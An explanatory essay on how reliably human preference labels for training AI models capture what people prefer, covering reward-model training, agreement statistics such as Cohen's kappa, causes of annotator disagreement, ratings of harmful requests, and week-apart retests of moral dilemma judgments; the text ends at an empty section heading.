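# Which parts of human preference can be learned reliably from labels

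## What a preference label records and what learning it reliably means

A preference label records a person's judgment that one answer or act is better than another, or of how good or harmful a single answer or act is. Companies that build AI models train on large numbers of these labels because nobody has managed to write down a formula for what makes an answer good. The annotators who supply the labels may be crowdworkers, experts or study participants. The best-known use of the labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped make the first ChatGPT a success. Researchers also ask annotators whether an act is wrong or a request is harmful, sometimes to train a model and sometimes to find out what people think.

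### From one comparison to a trained model

A user asked a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One answer used 356 words to work through a numbered list of factors. Another said in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. The pair comes from MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 comparisons in which four annotators judged each pair. They could choose either answer or declare a tie, and they marked whether the better one was significantly or slightly better. They disagreed about the necklace answers, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the pair to illustrate disagreements about length.

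Suppose one annotator liked the short answer. Her click becomes a row of data containing the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Developers use such rows in a method that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022 and that Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains step by step. Before any labels come in, developers train a language model on carefully written examples until it answers questions instead of just continuing text. They then use the labels to train a reward model, usually a copy of that language model with a small extra layer that turns a whole answer into a single score. In the last stage, the chatbot writes many answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point limits how much the chatbot changes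 to raise its score.

Training the reward model is a case of supervised learning: developers fit a model to examples for which people have already supplied the answer, so that it can predict the answer for new ones. Here the thing to predict is the annotator's choice. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

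Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. In training, the penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model gave the short necklace answer a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it gave 0.1, the penalty is 2.3 and the correction to the scores is much larger.

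Annotators disagree, so the theory works with proportions. The basic quantity in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, is the population share, p, which is the probability that an annotator drawn at random from everyone a developer might ask prefers one answer to another. If three quarters of the labels on the necklace pair favor the short answer, the gap that fits them best is the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25, or about 1.1.

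If the short answer's share of the labels is 0.75, it may be that three people in four always prefer it and the fourth never does, or that everyone wavers and picks it three times out of four. The Bradley-Terry formula has a score for each answer but no term for the person judging, so the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 1.1 in both cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, but preference datasets seldom include repeated questions.

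### Many preferences behind one click

A comparison label leaves out a lot, including the annotator's reason for the choice. In an example from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read, a user wants interesting flavorings for beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other suggests mayonnaise and mustard, and includes a strange remark about mayonnaise as a weapon. The annotator, asked which was more helpful, chose the mayonnaise answer. Gaze estimates show attention concentrated on the strange remark, but the label would be the same whether the remark amused the annotator or merely slowed their reading.

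Labels also often leave out how strongly the annotator preferred an answer. Lambert notes that some projects have annotators rate their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduce the rating to a simple choice before training. The chosen answer may also be wrong, because when both answers are wrong, the label marks the less bad of the two.

An annotator choosing between two responses may be weighing factual correctness, obedience to the instructions, tone or avoidance of harm. Moral questions also involve fairness, trade-offs between lives, and religious and political outlook. A reward model reduces whatever mixture of considerations the annotators had in mind to one number, and there is little reason to expect that labels capture them all equally well. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president, which has a right answer, with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic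 goldfish, which has no right answer.

For many problems in mathematics and programming, developers can now train a chatbot using software that checks its answers instead of human annotators. They also use AI models to produce many preference labels. Even so, leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, and people are still needed to establish what the correct label is. Human labels therefore matter most where no mechanical check exists, which is also where it is hardest to know whether a label is good.

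### Why two labels on one item can differ

Any account of reliable learning from labels has to start with why labels disagree, because different causes call for different remedies. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labeling the way survey researchers treat a questionnaire, as a measurement that can go wrong in identifiable ways. Its framework yields four reasons why two labels on the same item may differ.

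The item may be ambiguous. One request in HelpSteer2, a dataset similar to MultiPref, tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes itself as such a server, and the other displays the prompt where a user would type commands. Both are sensible responses to a vague instruction. In an example from Chew and colleagues, annotators must decide whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive, but they can't make a firm judgment without knowing the context.

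Annotators may differ in lasting ways, such as in their medical training, their strictness or how much detail they prefer. The same differences would appear if they were asked again a month later.

A tired or distracted annotator may mark a harmless remark as offensive in one session and correct the judgment in the next. This is noise in the strict sense, meaning variation in one person's answers to the same question that reflects no change of view. Answers can also change because the person's view has changed. Lambert lists as an open question whether long stretches of labeling themselves shift an annotator's preferences.

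Finally, annotators may read the question differently. Chew and colleagues imagine two people who each label "You're being ridiculous" twice. One calls it offensive both times and the other neither time, because they draw the line for "offensive" in different places. Similarly, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Because each annotator is consistent, this looks just like a lasting difference in values in the data. Fitting the chatbot to the user may make sense if values differ, but if annotators have answered different questions, the developer should rewrite the question.

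Chew and colleagues found evidence of these causes in 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another, and had reviewed the pooled judgments two months later. Departures from the consensus label varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between rounds (0.22). The odds of a departure were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, but this is partly because the researchers used the pattern of annotations to identify which items were ambiguous. The task also concerns logic more than taste, so differences between annotators could well be larger on questions of value.

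### Reliability, validity and three tests

Suppose a teacher wants to know how well her pupils write, so she gives them the same spelling test on Monday and Thursday. The pupils rank in nearly the same order both times. The test is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives nearly the same result. But it may not be valid, meaning that it may not measure what the teacher wanted to measure. A child can spell every word correctly and still write a dull, muddled story, and repeating the test would not reveal this. Reliability still matters for validity, because if the order of the pupils changed completely between Monday and Thursday, the test could not be a good measure of writing or of anything else that stays the same over three days.

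Preference labels can be consistent without measuring what a developer wants to measure. If annotators share a bias toward long answers, they will agree with one another and with their own earlier choices, but their labels will reliably measure length instead of the helpfulness the developer wanted.

Three tests bear on how far labels can carry a given kind of preference:

- **Agreement between annotators.** If two people usually give the same item the same label, more often than guessing at the observed label rates would produce, the result does not depend much on whom the developer happened to hire.
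- **Retest agreement.** If one person gives the same label on two occasions, the label reflects something steady in that person and not just the mood or wording of the moment.
- **Agreement across countries.** If the same pattern of judgments appears in many countries, it is not merely a local habit of the places where annotators live.

All three tests measure reliability in a broad sense, widening the sample from one person to many people and then to many populations. Passing them is good evidence that a pattern exists and that a model could learn it, but weaker evidence that it is the pattern the developer meant to teach. People who reliably disagree about religion fail the first test, but their labels may still accurately record what each of them believes.

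### Three starting views

Researchers come to these questions with different expectations, and much turns on what they would do with an item on which annotators split.

An optimistic view holds that models can learn widely shared moral judgments now, without waiting for philosophers to settle ethics. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) defends this view with ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral scenarios. It covers clear-cut cases and leaves out those on which annotators disagreed. This restriction is sensible, because a system that cannot predict that breaking into a building is normally wrong, even if a firefighter may do it, is not ready for harder judgments. But it also means that the remaining items have high agreement by construction, so success on them shows that a model can learn the shared part of morality, but not how large that part is.

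Work on pluralistic alignment, which aims at AI models that serve people with differing values, treats the discarded disagreements as information. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements in the two preference datasets they studied come from individual tastes and unclear requests, and that annotator error plays a minor role. In one example that divided annotators, the prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea and the other supplies a list. A majority vote on that pair would hide a real dispute about harm. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe a general move from treating disagreement as noise toward predicting it. They add that on hard tasks a majority can outvote the real experts.

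Hardly anyone in this camp thinks that all disagreement is worth keeping. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should fix disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, but record and study disagreement caused by personal beliefs. This is sound advice if developers can tell the two apart, but a single round of labels is often not enough to do so.

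Ghafouri and colleagues question whether annotators always have a preference to record. They argue that some labels are non-attitudes, answers from people who hold no view on the matter, and that others are constructed preferences, which people form while answering from whatever the question makes salient. If so, taking a majority and preserving the split are both premature, since each assumes that the labels express preferences. A probabilistic model can allow for wavering by treating an annotator who picks A three times in four as having a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept training on such labels when people are weighing real considerations, but they object that the same 75 percent could come from someone responding to the order of the answers or a turn of phrase, which a model should not learn.

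They think it plausible, however, that annotators have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, and that the usual methods recover those preferences. They expect problems mainly with abstract, unfamiliar and value-laden judgments. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting the unstable labels would produce a better reward model.

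## How far annotators agree about AI answers and harmful requests

Agreement between annotators is the easiest of the three tests to run, since a developer only needs a second label on the same item. Creators of preference datasets now often publish an agreement figure. These figures range from under 0.3 to almost 0.9, but they are not directly comparable, because much of the range comes from the choice of formula and from how many awkward labels the creators discarded before applying it.

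### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Suppose two people sort 100 requests to a chatbot into "harmful" and "harmless" and match on 80 of them. Whether 80 percent is good depends on how often they would have matched by guessing, and guessing succeeds more often when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, takes this into account:

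κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement two annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

If two annotators agree on 80 percent of requests and each calls half of the requests harmful, they would both say "harmful" by chance on 25 percent of requests and both say "harmless" on another 25 percent. Chance agreement, P_e, is then 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. If each instead calls 90 percent of the requests harmful, P_e rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18 = −0.11.

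The figure is negative because the two annotators never agreed that a request was harmless. Each labeled only 10 requests "harmless", and they disagreed on 20 requests, so every request that one called harmless, the other called harmful. All 80 matches are requests that both called harmful, the label each annotator gave to 90 of the 100 requests.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item belongs to one category. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use what they remember about a user's preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement is 99.5 percent, but kappa is exactly 0 because someone who accepted every pair without reading it would have matched the second annotator just as often. A sample with only one rejection cannot show whether two people would reject the same things, so the zero does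 not mean that the annotators were careless.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), annotators judged whether differently worded instructions ask a chatbot for an exact number of something. They answered yes 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the wording, but kappa was only 0.54, with a 95 percent interval from 0.34 to 0.72. The sample is small, but the raw percentages suggest that people read an explicit, countable instruction in much the same way.

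Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement rather than agreement. To calculate it, researchers divide the amount of disagreement they observe by the amount that chance alone would produce, then subtract the result from 1. Its main advantage is flexibility, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*. It works with any number of annotators and allows missing labels, so it suits crowdsourced data in which a thousand people each label a few dozen items. It can also give some disagreements more weight than others, so that ratings of 1 and 5 count as a greater disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. When two annotators label every item using simple categories, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa.

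Two variants of kappa have some of this flexibility. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators, and weighted kappa treats near misses as partial agreement. With the common quadratic weighting, a four-point gap on a rating scale counts as sixteen times the disagreement of a one-point gap. Researchers often describe all these coefficients using a verbal scale from 1977, on which values in the 0.40s are "moderate". James points out that the thresholds are not universally accepted and that scores from different measures are not always comparable.

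### Agreement rates since 2022

In 2022, the AI company Anthropic released one of the first large public datasets for RLHF. It has only one label per pair, so its reliability could be measured only after other researchers relabeled parts of it. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students in a graduate computer science course judge 720 of the pairs, with two students per pair. The students could choose either answer or neither, and they made the same choice on 59 percent of pairs. They used the three options 43, 37 and 20 percent of the time, and random choices at those rates would have matched on about 36 percent of pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.40. If "neither" counts as compatible with either answer, agreement rises to 81 percent, which means the students chose opposite answers on about a fifth of the pairs.

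The same students also rated each answer separately, from 1 to 5. They agreed about as much as in the direct choices, but the pairs that caused serious disagreement were mostly different, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This complicates the consensus filter, the practice of removing items on which annotators disagreed. Dropping the most disputed pairs raised kappa for the direct choices from 0.40 to 0.64, but a filter based on the separate ratings would have removed largely different pairs.

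*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the same dataset's labels against eight high-scoring reward models. All eight matched the original label on 37 percent of pairs, and none did on 7 percent. Three people then relabeled 160 pairs from across the range between those extremes and wrote down their reasons. They could also call both answers good or both bad. Kappa ranged from fair (above 0.2) to moderate (above 0.4).

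Based on the written reasons, plain mislabeling explained 64 percent of the cases where all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label. In one of them, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The original annotator preferred an answer that suggests board games again over one that proposes dancing, hiking and cooking together. Mislabeling explained only 2 percent of the cases where the three new annotators failed to agree with one another. More often, they had different standards for how good an answer had to be (37 percent), judged by different criteria (29 percent) or faced a question that was a matter of taste (28 percent).

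More recent datasets give somewhat higher figures. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, people agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 pairs. *InterMT* (2025), which covers conversations that mix text and images, reports 81 to 86 percent agreement across nine aspects of quality. Agreement rose by roughly two to five points when its annotators also had to give feedback in words, on the three aspects that have figures both with and without such feedback. Having to give a reason may make people look more carefully, or it may push them toward reasons that are easy to defend.

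Higher agreement does not always mean that labels are more reliable. AI models that labeled the *TaP* pairs agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time, well above the human rate. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that models agree with one another more than humans do, and they suspect that the models share biases and lack diversity.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89, for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair, but the team kept only the three labels that agreed best, and discarded the pair if those three were still far apart. They credit the high agreement to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The kappa therefore describes the consistency of the filtered dataset, and is a much weaker guide to how often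 two qualified people would agree on a new pair.

Zhang and colleagues provide something closer to that figure for two datasets, because they obtained the individual labels, including those on disputed items. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. Unfiltered kappas between about 0.25 and 0.45 look typical for open-ended chatbot answers, and I would treat anything much higher as a reason to check what the dataset's creators removed.

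### Which criteria annotators share

An overall preference combines several judgments, and annotators agree on some more than others. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) give the best breakdown in *HelpSteer2*. They had at least three people rate every answer on five criteria, and reported agreement as weighted kappa at three stages of cleaning.

| Criterion | First labels | After clearer guidelines and removal of outlying labels | After removal of disputed items |
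|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Cleaning removed about half of all the annotations. But annotators agreed most on correctness and helpfulness at every stage, including the first, so the filter did not create this difference. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.94 in the final dataset, which suggests that annotators who find an answer correct usually also find it helpful.

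Kappa for coherence is probably low because almost all the answers were coherent, rather than because annotators disagreed about what coherence is. The answers averaged 3.64 out of a possible 4, and kappa tends to be low when ratings vary little.

Agreement on verbosity ratings doesn't show that annotators agree about how wordy an answer should be, because they were rating how wordy it is. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is only 0.06. That could mean that length hardly mattered to anyone, or that the preferences of people who like detail cancelled out those of people who don't. The disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined in the same dataset suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

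Agreement also varies by subject. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts from a pool of 16 compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.43, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and for science and technology (0.48), where more of the content can be checked. It was lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). The gap is modest, and the experts were far from unanimous even on legal topics.

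Annotators seem to disagree about how well answers meet each criterion, not just about whether, say, truth matters more than helpfulness. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, using MultiPref, whose annotators compared answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. They applied a rule that names a winner only if one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted an annotator's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6 percent) when it used that annotator's own criterion scores. This rose to 780 cases (28.8 percent) when it used the average scores of the other three annotators. The gap was almost the same when it used a single other annotator's scores.

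Annotators therefore already disagreed in their scores about which answer was more helpful or more truthful, before weighing those criteria against each other. However, the rule skips every comparison in which the criteria conflict, which is where weights would matter most. Annotators may also decide which answer they like and then score the criteria to match, which would make their own scores look like better predictors than they are. Either way, splitting "better" into named criteria does not by itself produce agreement.

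Expertise does not clearly increase agreement. HelpSteer3 used annotators with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code, and their kappas (0.89 and 0.90) were about the same as the general annotators' (0.90). This is only weak evidence for or against an effect of expertise, because the groups judged different items and the kappas were calculated after filtering. The experts who judged research reports, whose labels were not filtered in this way, agreed only moderately, as did the students who relabeled Anthropic's data.

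A crowd can also give a good collective answer when its members disagree. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), crowdworkers rated political statements on seven dimensions. They agreed so little that the researchers advise against using internal agreement as a signal. Yet the researchers judged the crowd's truthfulness ratings reliable and found that they could be used to predict expert verdicts. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions. This works when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a politician's claim about unemployment is true, but it is less clear what the average approaches when the question is which of two poems is better.

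### What lies behind the disagreements

The study by Zhang and colleagues is the fullest account of what annotators disagree about. They called a pair of answers divergent if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By that standard, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The researchers read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of causes. Three of them then classified the disagreements in 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

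The list has ten causes in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
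| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, fabrications and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research found that annotators on average prefer longer answers, but the divergent pairs show that some prefer shorter ones. Annotators also disagree about format, such as whether an answer should be written as paragraphs, a list or sections with headings. Complexity concerns how much the answer assumes the reader knows, as with two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical than the other. Differences in taste come up mostly in creative requests, such as a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky".

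The refusal figures differ sharply between the datasets, most likely because their prompts differ. MultiPref includes requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data, while HelpSteer2 consists mainly of everyday ChatGPT prompts. Where such requests appear, people disagree about how to refuse as well as whether to refuse. One annotator may want an explanation of what is wrong with the question, while another may want a short apology.

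Errors are the one class that fits the traditional view of disagreement as noise, though only partly. An annotator who misses a false statement has made a mistake, but two annotators who both notice it may still differ about how much it spoils an otherwise useful answer. The shares come from small samples and could easily be off by ten points, but they would have to be off by much more for mistakes to be the main cause.

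Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's outputs differ between choices that annotators share and choices that divide them. They trained some models on each dataset with only the majority choice as the label for each pair, and others with every annotator's label as a separate example. On held-out MultiPref pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.79. The average was 0.80 when annotators diverged, and 0.82 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

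Training on every label lowered the model's confidence almost equally on agreed pairs, to 0.67, and divergent ones, to 0.66. The results for HelpSteer2 were only slightly better, at 0.72 and 0.68. In principle this training should help, since the Bradley-Terry formula turns a split vote into a smaller gap between scores. But a reward model gets no votes for a new pair, so it has to predict disagreement from the text alone. Because it gives each answer a single score, it can represent that prediction only in the gap between scores.

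A second measure shows the failure more clearly. It is how often the model's scores correctly distinguish a randomly chosen divergent pair from a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing would score 0.50. The standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger reward models from other developers scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

To address this, the researchers had the model predict a spread as well as an average for each answer, so that an answer could be well liked overall and still divisive. This raised the measure to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. A version that predicted the whole distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. A model can therefore learn to detect some disagreement from the text, though 0.65 is still far from reliable.

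AI models used as judges behave similarly. One standard judging setup declared a winner on 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73 percent of those on which they agreed. When annotators were divided over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge favored the answer that complied 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent of the time. A chatbot whose developer wants it to refuse whenever people are split would lose points for doing so consistently.

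### Disagreement about harmful requests

Annotators may agree more about harm than about style, but some of that agreement does not help much in choosing between two answers. In the relabeling of Anthropic's data by Yeh and colleagues, kappa was higher on the harmlessness half than on the helpfulness half. However, annotators often agreed on the harmlessness half by calling both answers bad, an option the original annotators did not have.

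Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, studied requests instead of answers. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from entirely benign to plainly harmful. The firearms series, for example, runs from a question about how to buy a gun legally to a request for a smuggling guide. A search algorithm then picked 150 of the more than 62,000 candidates, a set that covered many kinds of harm and was heavily weighted toward the middle of the scale.

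A hundred American annotators then each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The instructions used a question about the weather in Seattle and a question about how to traffic children across borders as examples of the two ends of the scale. Annotators relied on their own values to rate everything in between. Because they all rated the same prompts, differences between them can't come from some annotators having been given more harmful prompts, as they can in most crowdsourced data.

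Average ratings rose with the intended level of harm (correlation 0.59), and annotators disagreed most at middle to fairly high levels, roughly 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive prompts asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. A student, a clinician or a person in danger could have sent that message, and the annotators could not tell which.

The researchers next examined what predicts a rating. Features of the prompt, such as the kind of act, its likely effects and the values at stake, explained 27 percent of the variation. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime drew higher ratings, while those involving psychological or social harm drew lower ones. Annotators' traits, which included demographics and questionnaire answers on values, morality and empathy, explained 2 percent on their own and 7 percent when the analysis included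 interactions between traits. People who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more gave higher ratings, while annotators who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones.

The 2 percent is the share of variation that these particular traits predict, not the full share that comes from differences between people. Two people with the same age, politics and education can draw the line in different places, and an annotator can be consistently strict for reasons that no questionnaire picks up. The researchers also replaced their prompt features with a language model's internal representation of the text, which raised the explained share to at most 39 percent. Much of the variation therefore remains unexplained by the measured traits or by what a simple model can pick up from the wording. Some of it may come from individual annotators being inconsistent, which the study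 did not measure.

Predicting each person's ratings separately gives a better idea of how much individual annotators matter. The researchers showed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, one annotator's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale. The error was 25 points when the examples were the group's average ratings, and 26 with no examples. When the model used a written summary of the person's values, which it had inferred from the same ratings, the error was 23. Newer and larger models did about as well as GPT-4.1.

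An improvement of five points means that a person's earlier ratings help predict their later ones, so the ratings are not pure noise. The model may have learned that someone worries about privacy more than about drugs, or only that they rarely give ratings above 60. Both are lasting differences between people, but the first would be more useful for adapting a chatbot to its users. An error of 20 points is still large enough to move a prompt from acceptable to questionable.

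These figures don't measure how often people disagree about the requests chatbots ordinarily receive. PluriHarms took nearly two thirds of its prompts from the three middle levels of the scale, and only about 2 percent from the two ends, because the researchers wanted cases that divide people. They also included six clear-cut prompts as a check. The three harmful ones, including a request for skyscrapers that a car bomb could easily destroy, averaged 92 out of 100, and the three benign ones, such as a question about tailoring a résumé, averaged 7. If most everyday requests resemble the résumé question, raw agreement on them would be far higher than in PluriHarms, but kappa could still be low because so few of them would be harmful.

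## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

Two annotators who disagree may each hold a settled view, or both may be wavering. Asking them the same question again can show which, but few preference datasets repeat questions, so much of the evidence comes from research on moral judgment.

### What can spoil a retest

Memory makes people's preferences look more stable than they are, because someone who remembers choosing the short answer on Monday may choose it again on Thursday just to be consistent. But someone who thinks the question over and reaches a better view will give a different label, which makes the data look noisy even though the person had good reason to change it. A longer gap between the two occasions reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds.

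Researchers mainly disguise repeated items to keep annotators from remembering their first answers. They rename the characters in a story, swap the left and right options, or mix the repeated items with dozens of new ones. Changes of mind are harder to handle, because the second label looks the same whether the annotator reconsidered or made a mistake. Researchers usually collect the two labels within a few days of each other, and a small number also ask annotators afterwards whether they changed their minds.

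Even when annotators only describe answers, their ratings change a little from one time to the next. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two chatbot answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 19 of 24 cases for similarity of meaning, 18 for form and 16 for overall similarity, and no rating moved by more than one point. These annotators only had to say how alike the answers were, not which was better, so their consistency is probably close to the best a developer could expect from preference labels.

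### Six dilemmas, a week apart

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) tested moral judgments with six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. People rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. They rated the same acts again six to eight days later, with the characters renamed. Of 461 recruits, 288 completed both rounds and passed the attention checks. Nearly all of them were British.

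For the average dilemma, 49 percent of people changed their rating, typically by about two points. About half of these changes left people on the same side. But 14 percent of all people switched sides on whether the character should act, moving 3.6 points on average. Another 11 percent or so moved to or from the midpoint, "neither". A researcher who used a single dilemma to sort people into supporters and opponents of sacrifice would therefore put about one in seven of them on the opposite side a week later.

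In the group, 46 percent of people never crossed the midpoint on any dilemma, a third crossed it on one, and about a fifth crossed it on two or more. Removing a few unreliable people would therefore not solve the problem.

The researchers also calculated the correlation between first and second ratings, the usual measure of retest reliability in psychology. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first ratings don't help predict the second. The average was 0.66, slightly below the 0.70 that psychologists conventionally consider adequate.

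| Dilemma | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 30% | 8% | 0.61 |
| Footbridge | 48% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Baby | 51% | 12% | 0.74 |
| Shark | 55% | 16% | 0.62 |
| Expedition | 55% | 16% | 0.66 |
| Gas | 56% | 20% | 0.55 |

Transplant had the fewest changes and the fewest reversals, but the second-lowest correlation. In the usual version, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person for their organs, and most people firmly reject this. The ratings fit that pattern. Seventy percent of people gave exactly the same rating both times. Those who crossed the midpoint moved by 4.6 points on average, so most of them must have started or finished near one end of the scale.

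The correlation is low because people's answers differed little from one another. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question twice and 10 of them switch, five in each direction. If half the group says yes each time, the correlation is 0.80. If only 10 people say yes each time, it is 0.44, even though just as many people switched. Kappa falls for much the same reason when one label is far more common than the other. For a developer who wants to know whether a label would be the same next week, the share of answers that switch is the first measure to check.

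Philosophers designed dilemmas to set one moral concern against another, which might make them an unfair test. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore compared their result with earlier retests. Helzer and colleagues had asked people twice for yes-or-no verdicts on five dilemmas, at least eight days apart, and also reported a correlation of 0.66. However, they correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas. Averaging cancels some of the noise in single answers, so the individual verdicts in that study may have been less steady than the ratings in the later one.

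The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks how far people agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, rather than presenting dilemmas. One team found retest correlations from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity, and another found 0.46 for fairness and 0.75 for purity. The correlations for dilemmas fall within this range, which is some evidence that instability isn't limited to dilemmas. The comparison is rough because the studies used different scales and retest intervals, and each questionnaire score combines several statements.

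### Whether people had reasons to change

Changed answers would matter less if people had thought about the dilemmas and improved their views. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round after another six to eight days, and 241 people completed it properly. Answers were slightly steadier between the second and third rounds, with 12 percent of people crossing the midpoint on the average dilemma and the correlation rising to 0.74. People may have been settling on their views, but they may also have begun to remember their answers.

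A change of mind based on reasons should last, but most of these changes did not. People who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing back between the second and third. Tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness did not predict who changed their ratings. They were at most weakly linked to crossing the midpoint, and in opposite directions.

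The researchers also asked people whether they had reconsidered their answers between rounds. Forty-seven percent said they had thought about a dilemma outside the study or discussed it with someone, and 16 percent said they had changed their mind as a result. This 16 percent accounted for about 17 percent of the changed ratings and 19 percent of the reversals, so they changed their answers hardly more than everyone else did. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people are not always good judges of why they changed an answer, and suggest that presenting arguments between rounds would be a firmer test. But on all three checks, most of the changes look like noise.

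They also consider the more charitable explanation that people may hold steady views about real decisions but not take invented ones seriously enough to apply them. That would reflect better on human morality, but it wouldn't help developers much, because their annotators mostly judge invented cases too.

### Obvious cases and close calls

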